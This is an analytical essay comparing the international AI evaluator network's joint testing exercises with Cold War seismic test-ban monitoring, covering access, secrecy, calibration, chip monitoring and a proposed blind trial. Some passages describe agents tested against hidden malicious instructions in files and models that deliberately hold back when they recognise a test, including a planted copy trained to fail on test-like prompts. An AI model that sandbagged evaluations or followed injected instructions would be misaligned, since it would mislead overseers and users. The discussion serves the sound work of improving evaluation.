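The same nine members ran a third exercise and published it in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest to date, and the network does not seem to have run another since. The exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line or an e-mail account and work through a task in several steps.

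Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models on about 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the agents could do no real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. Still others were harmless requests that were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

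The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent, well below the scores in the second exercise. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools, so the failure rates overstate how often the agents behaved dangerously. Execution failures affected about 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English.

An agent could also score higher on safety because it was less capable. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The institute expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

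People disagreed with the judges more often than before. Depending on the language, they disagreed with one judge on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and with the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The institutes concluded that they should settle such cases before a test begins.

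Britain led the part on hacking. Its institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 79 tasks from the Intercode collection and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each task. They first agreed on a common set-up, then varied one setting at a time. In one baseline, Model E solved about 68 per cent of the Intercode tasks and 10 per cent of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 57 and 8 per cent.

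Most of the variations made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts per task. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, did matter for Model E, whose results worsened above 0.85. Model F barely reacted, probably because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. The same temperature therefore had a different effect on each model. (The list of lessons at the end of the account appears to swap the two models.)

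The testing environment contained faults too. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The agents could have worked around most of these faults, so it is unclear how much they lowered the scores.

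### An agreed method, 2026

Singapore and South Korea followed up the work on data leaks on their own. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can complete ordinary multi-step office tasks without exposing sensitive data. In a later account, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) explain that agents in the third exercise had struggled with such data even when nobody was attacking them.

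The network as a whole began writing down what its members agreed on. In February 2026 it published a list of shared practices and open questions. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* introduced the list, as did *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, a notice from NIST, the US standards agency. In July the network completed its first full guidance document, mainly for independent companies and organisations that test AI.

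Much of the guidance addresses problems that the exercises exposed. Under it, evaluators should decide in advance what they are measuring, and record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the temperature and the version of their code. They should keep the full replies, report the uncertainty of each score and check any automated judge against human markers. They should mark all models the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model to find out the best it can do. This would allow the American approach to SQuAD2.0, provided the evaluators document it.

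They should also avoid refining their prompts on the tasks they use for the final score, because the prompts may then fit those tasks unusually well. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for refining the set-up and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. Testing on fewer tasks makes the final score less precise. With 100 tasks, perhaps 22 would remain for the final test, and the standard error of a 30 per cent score would rise from 4.6 to 9.8 percentage points. A larger set of tasks would reduce this problem.

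The agreement does not cover the institutes' tests of agents, their attempts to break a model's safeguards, their studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. These are harder to standardise, and they matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members planned to work on agents next.

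### Access to models

The joint exercises relied mainly on open-weight models, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. They do need permission to test the most capable closed models, especially before release. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute also relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit its tests before release with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but it cannot compel a company to share a model, and no law guarantees it a minimum time for testing.

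In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration reversed the decision in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access.

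A member of the network had thus interrupted another member's testing. The companies can also interrupt testing without a government request. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The institutes also limit what they publish. The account of the first exercise names the model and gives its scores. The second account names both models but doesn't show which score belongs to which. The third doesn't name any of the models tested, so outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly. In a post for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods. It would still withhold test questions that developers might train on, and material that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

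The European Union's AI Act goes beyond voluntary access. It allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and require companies to provide access, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. An accompanying code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible. The Commission's AI Office is both a regulator and a member of the network. It was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

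## What carries over from seismologists to AI evaluators

Writers on AI governance often cite the test-ban monitoring network as a precedent, but few mention the seismologists who designed it. Few governments would have accepted a ban on underground tests without monitoring, but seismologists could monitor tests well by the late 1960s, and the treaty took another quarter of a century. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is therefore only partly right when he argues, in the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, that seismic monitoring made such a ban possible.

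In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) cites the GSE's work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. He wants the United States and China to test ways of monitoring AI training before their negotiating positions harden. He also calls the GSE an imperfect model, because it took two decades and worked within an existing arms-control system.

Others draw a similar lesson without naming the group. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security says in the same interview as Fist that engineers can build the tools for checking an agreement before governments decide what to govern. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with enough authority and precedent for governments to close the gaps quickly if they later want to.

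The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is another popular precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites it, along with the IMS, to show that rivals have developed verification methods together while competing in weapons. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, also cites Vela Uniform, the American research programme that transformed seismology. The experiment is a weaker precedent than it looks because the two governments already had a 150-kiloton limit, so they knew exactly what they wanted to measure.

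Some authors prefer other precedents. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studies five security arrangements for lessons about AI, but not the test ban. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) looks to the UN's climate panel, whose scientists review published research and whose member governments approve the summary line by line. Such a panel could tell governments what researchers know about AI, but it would not build or test a monitoring system.

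Few if any published works compare the GSE's trials with the joint exercises of the AI evaluator network, so most of the parallels between the two are untested inferences from their histories.

| | Group of Scientific Experts | AI evaluator network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from both Cold War blocs and from non-aligned states | Nine countries and the European Commission, without China |
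| Parent body | The forum that later negotiated the treaty | No treaty forum |
| What they measure | Waves that cross borders | Models that a developer must share, unless they are open-weight |
| Known cases | Explosions of known yield and position | Hardly any |
| Trials | Three global tests in 20 years | Three joint exercises in two years |
| Who ran the instruments | Every participating country | Mainly the institutes that led each exercise |

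### Practices worth copying

The AI institutes have already started technical work before negotiations, since they test models together with no treaty in prospect. But they are not working towards a system for checking whether a country is keeping an agreement. Their 2026 guidance does not describe one, whereas the GSE had an outline of one within two years of its first meeting.

The evaluators also hold trials, which have exposed faults similar to those found in the GSE's trials. The seismologists lost messages in 1984 because of wrong headers, and a token limit helped distort Singapore's first mathematics score in 2024. Neither group would likely have found these problems just by discussing methods.

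The GSE's first global test also ran for two months and showed whether 75 stations could deliver data every day. The AI exercises have used fixed sets of tasks, so they provide little evidence of whether the institutes could test one new model after another on schedule. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint exercise after the third. Singapore and South Korea have continued on a smaller scale. This fits the GSE's practice, since Dahlman recalls that most of the group's tests were small and involved a few institutions.

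Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests themselves, but no document shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes had the least control over the judges. It is unclear from the documents whether Kenya and Canada chose these smaller roles.

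In the GSE's tests, every country that supplied data ran its own stations, even though the central processing took place in Moscow or Washington. A small participant could therefore compare the centre's bulletin with its own recordings. Adan and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which every participant has direct access to the models, leads at least one part of the exercise, and is free to publish.

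AI evaluators are furthest behind seismologists in calibration. Seismologists learned how magnitude relates to yield by recording explosions of known yield. In the AI exercises, nobody knew the model's true abilities beforehand. When institutes agreed on a score, they showed that they had run the test in much the same way, but they could all have missed something the model was able to do. Comparing automated judges with human markers is a start, but it calibrates only one part of the evaluation. To calibrate the rest, evaluators would need models whose abilities someone had set deliberately.

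Developers could help with this. In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) cite the exchange of technical data under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent, and argue that governments and companies can share how they test AI systems without revealing how they make them perform well. The precedent is a little discouraging, because the two sides did not exchange yields until 1988.

Leaving the verdict to governments is easier to copy, and the network has in effect done so. It does not judge whether a model or a country has broken a rule. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose that under a future AI treaty, unusual computing activity should instead trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that governments tend not to demand one when the suspected country has a powerful patron. An automatic trigger would avoid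 the 30 council votes that the CTBT requires for an inspection. But governments that insisted on such a vote in 1996 would probably resist it, especially if false alarms could bring inspectors into sensitive sites.

Data and judgement are also harder to separate in AI. A seismic bulletin can list the time, place and magnitude of an event without a judgement on whether anyone did wrong, but a safety score depends on somebody's view of what counts as harm. The human markers in the third exercise did not always agree on that. An international body could publish scores and let governments decide what to do about them, but its members would first have to settle many questions about what counts as harm.

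Trials also train people. Many GSE experts later helped build the treaty's monitoring system, and the report by Seah and colleagues on the third AI exercise lists 70 contributors who now have some experience working together. Governments may struggle to keep them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Seismologists rarely had such offers. Longer postings for foreign specialists, like those at the prototype data centre in Arlington, would at least spread experience beyond the institutes that lead the exercises.

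### Access, secrecy and rivals

Seismologists can record seismic waves without anyone's permission, but evaluators can test a closed model only if the company gives them access. A government can also interrupt that access, as the White House did in September 2026.

*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about solar geoengineering, describes the test-ban network as measuring explosions itself instead of auditing what governments report. Testing an AI model is closer to an audit, because the evaluator relies on the developer to hand over the right model and cannot detect a model the developer withholds.

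Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent to a seismic wave, because anyone can download and test them, but they trail the leading companies' models by several months. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking ability for most of 2025, and a somewhat shorter one since. Evaluators who test only open models therefore learn roughly what the leading companies' models could do half a year ago.

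Secrecy is a related problem. Earthquake recordings were useful to science and revealed little about weapons, while details of AI models are commercial property and sometimes state secrets. Pouget and colleagues see this secrecy as an obstacle even to writing a report on AI's risks. The non-profit OpenMined, the AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated one partial remedy, which Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification*. The participants could inspect the code, run it on private data from more than one organisation, and see the result without seeing one another's data.

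This method can also hide the test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass them. Harack thinks the hardware it relies on is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. AI evaluators are in much the same position as the British and Norwegian teams that tried to confirm a warhead without seeing its design.

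The GSE included both superpowers, while the AI network has no Chinese member. NIST writes that the American institute will use the network's discussions to advocate American interests as well as good measurement. That alone need not spoil the work, since governments also appointed the GSE's members. But results that only the United States and its partners have agreed on are unlikely to persuade China.

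There are some openings for wider cooperation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the two governments restarted a dialogue on AI risks after Presidents Trump and Xi met. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests using official and unofficial talks to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group on testing. From China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* asks scientists in both countries and elsewhere to work out together which abilities to test and how to check them without exposing trade secrets.

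These are only proposals, and on 8 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in AI development on the grounds that China would not pause. Joint testing does not require a pause, though. American and Soviet seismologists began working together in the GSE while both countries were still exploding nuclear devices.

### Measuring without an agreed limit

An underground explosion happens at a particular time and place and has a yield. Governments argued about which yields to ban, but they knew what they were measuring. AI has no comparable event or unit. According to the AI Security Institute, evaluators have not agreed whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm.

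The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things governments might want to verify, from the computing power used in training to the results of safety tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would set a computing-power threshold above which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits. No international agreement yet sets such a threshold.

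The GSE also had no target, but it could tell diplomats roughly how small an event its network would detect. Evaluators could do something similar. Suppose that a model fails all of *n* independent tasks drawn from a large pool. The evaluators can then say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on the whole pool is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. The harder set of hacking problems in the third exercise had 40 tasks, so a model that failed them all could still have a success rate of up to 7 per cent. Bringing the limit down to 1 per cent would take 299 tasks.

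The result resembles NORSAR's threshold monitoring, because it gives the largest ability the test could have missed. An expert group could work out the cost of checking several possible limits and let diplomats choose, as Peter Marshall's group did with its six networks. But the calculation holds only if the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability and the model performs in the test as it would elsewhere.

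### When the subject can react

Unlike rock, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues more generally that testing methods rely on assumptions about behaviour that AI agents weaken by design.

More tasks would not solve this problem. A model that holds back whenever it recognises a test could fail 299 tasks as easily as 40, and the calculated limit would become tighter without becoming correct. Seismologists had a similar problem when extra stations produced a smaller error ellipse around the wrong location. They corrected the error using explosions at known locations, and evaluators could try the same approach using models trained to hold back.

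Seismologists also faced people who might try to deceive them, but decoupling a nuclear test requires a large chamber. A developer who wants a model to fail a known test doesn't have to build anything.

Evaluators might have a better chance of noticing if they could look inside the model, but Harack writes that developers generally let outsiders only ask questions and read the replies. Even full access might not settle a dispute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cautions that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not yet mature enough to convince all experts.

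### Twenty years is too long

The GSE needed 20 years and three global tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so an AI group that took as long would go through 10 to 40 cycles. Existing AI exercises are also slow by this standard. The network published its third exercise in July 2025, and the full account by Seah and colleagues followed in January 2026. Open-weight models can catch up with the closed models that led at the time of the first publication in about the same period.

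But the GSE spent much of its time waiting for governments. It had a design in 1978, and treaty negotiations began only in 1994. An AI group with willing governments could move faster. Daley proposes short cycles of testing and revision, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Short cycles would suit the technology, but it is unclear whether rivals can learn to trust each other that quickly. Soviet experts stayed away from workshops outside Geneva for many years.

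Shared methods can outlast any one model, just as the GSE's plan outlasted its equipment. Digital recordings and satellite links replaced paper and telex, but Dahlman notes that the treaty's network still follows the basic 1978 design. Some of what the AI evaluators have learned also seems likely to last. Whatever model they test, they will need to record token limits, keep full replies and check automated judges against people. Seah and colleagues reused the second exercise's method, adding a second judge and more detailed marking because of what that exercise had shown.

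The parallel is limited because rock and explosions stayed the same while the seismologists' equipment improved. A 1992 formula for yield is still useful, but a set of test questions loses much of its value once the best models can answer nearly all of them. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot already suspected this had happened to at least two of their sets. The change from chatbots to agents also made the automated judges less reliable. The methods for running and checking a test will probably last, while evaluators keep replacing the tasks.

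The CTBT shows the risk of fixing too much in a treaty, because nobody can yet amend its list of stations. Dahlman warned that monitoring systems defined by a treaty could become obsolete as science advances. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by specifying how experts choose and replace tests, without naming the tests.

### Monitoring chips instead of models

Daley, Fist and Egan focus mainly on monitoring computing power, which resembles seismology more than testing models does. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips that use a lot of electricity and need cooling, so the data centre is hard to hide. Fist estimates that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those, and large American cloud companies use around 70 per cent. A few companies could therefore supply much of the information needed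 for monitoring.

Egan adds that signals such as a chip's energy use and running time may show whether a data centre is training a model or only running one, although the research is at an early stage. The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American AI research institute, proposes tracking chips and then checking that they are not being used for large-scale training. Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres and counting the chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a global network to combine data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, partly following the CTBTO's example.

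These measurements do not depend on how a model behaves in a test and could remain useful through several generations of models. But they require more cooperation than seismology does. Electricity use measured from outside does not reveal what the chips are computing. According to Egan, users of current chips can often prove claims about how they have used them, but only claims they want to make. Many chips are probably already in places that nobody tracks.

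Computing power may also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Daley points out that more efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model within the same computing limit, and that models can gain abilities by using more computation when they answer, without a new training run. A treaty limit based on computing power would have to change as this happened.

Daley is mainly concerned that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records that expose a forbidden training run may also show how quickly a country could put its computers to military use. Governments therefore restrict the records, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents then use the doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Test-ban opponents used uncertainty about decoupling in a similar way, but seismic recordings revealed few secrets. Monitoring data centres could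 reveal more, as inspecting warheads can.

A group that tested such a system would need people other than today's evaluators, such as chip makers, cloud companies and hardware security specialists. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes the research community as still in its infancy and short of people and money. That is closer to seismology in 1959, when the Berkner panel found the field too underdeveloped to monitor a test ban, than to seismology when the GSE first met.

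### An AI trial on the pattern of 1984

Daley calls for joint tests but does not specify one. The GSE's first global test suggests a modest design, meant to test the institutes' methods before anyone has to rely on them.

All ten members of the network should take part, including the United States, which missed the third exercise. Each institute would run the models itself, with extra computing power for those that need it. One coordinator would track faults and get them fixed during the trial, as Peter McGregor did in 1984.

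If the organisers used only open-weight models, they could also invite a Chinese institute, since no company would have to reveal anything new. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that the American institute has tested DeepSeek's models and that a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models. If full membership were too large a step, the Chinese institute could run the same tests at home and exchange results. Similarly small steps led to the Soviet Union hosting a data centre in 1984.

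The trial would need models with known properties. A separate team could prepare four copies of one open-weight model:

| Copy | Preparation | What the trial would measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Whether the institutes' scores agree |
| B | Training in a harmless skill, such as writing an invented computer language | Whether they measure a known ability correctly |
| C | The same training, plus training to fail when a prompt looks like a test | Whether they notice that the model is holding back |
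| D | None, so it is identical to A | How much one institute's scores vary |

The institutes would not know which copy was which, and each would submit its scores and the full replies before seeing anyone else's. Human markers would work without seeing the automated verdicts, which were available to them in the third exercise.

Suppose the team that prepared copy C knows that the copy can solve 60 of 100 problems when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. Two institutes report 22 and 25, and a third reports 57. In an ordinary joint exercise, the first two would seem to confirm each other and the third would look mistaken. Because the team knows the figure is 60, it can tell that only the third institute found the hidden ability.

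A planted ability may be easier to find than one a model has acquired by accident, so good results would be encouraging but not conclusive. Seismologists have a similar difficulty when they use chemical explosions to study nuclear ones.

After its first test, the GSE asked for at least six weeks of preparation. If an AI trial allowed six weeks for preparation, four for testing and eight for writing the report, it would take a little over four months, and the institutes could run two a year. Newer models would appear during the trial, but this would matter little because the trial would measure the evaluators.

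The public report should name the base model and give every institute's settings, scores and mistakes. Because the planted skill is harmless, the organisers could publish the questions too, and use new ones next time. They should also state beforehand which decision the results are meant to inform, as France's institute recommends in advice summarised by the AI Security Institute. That decision might be which methods governments should use if they later disagree about a real model. AI has no equivalent of the CD, so the organisers would have to send the report directly to governments, including those that had not taken part.
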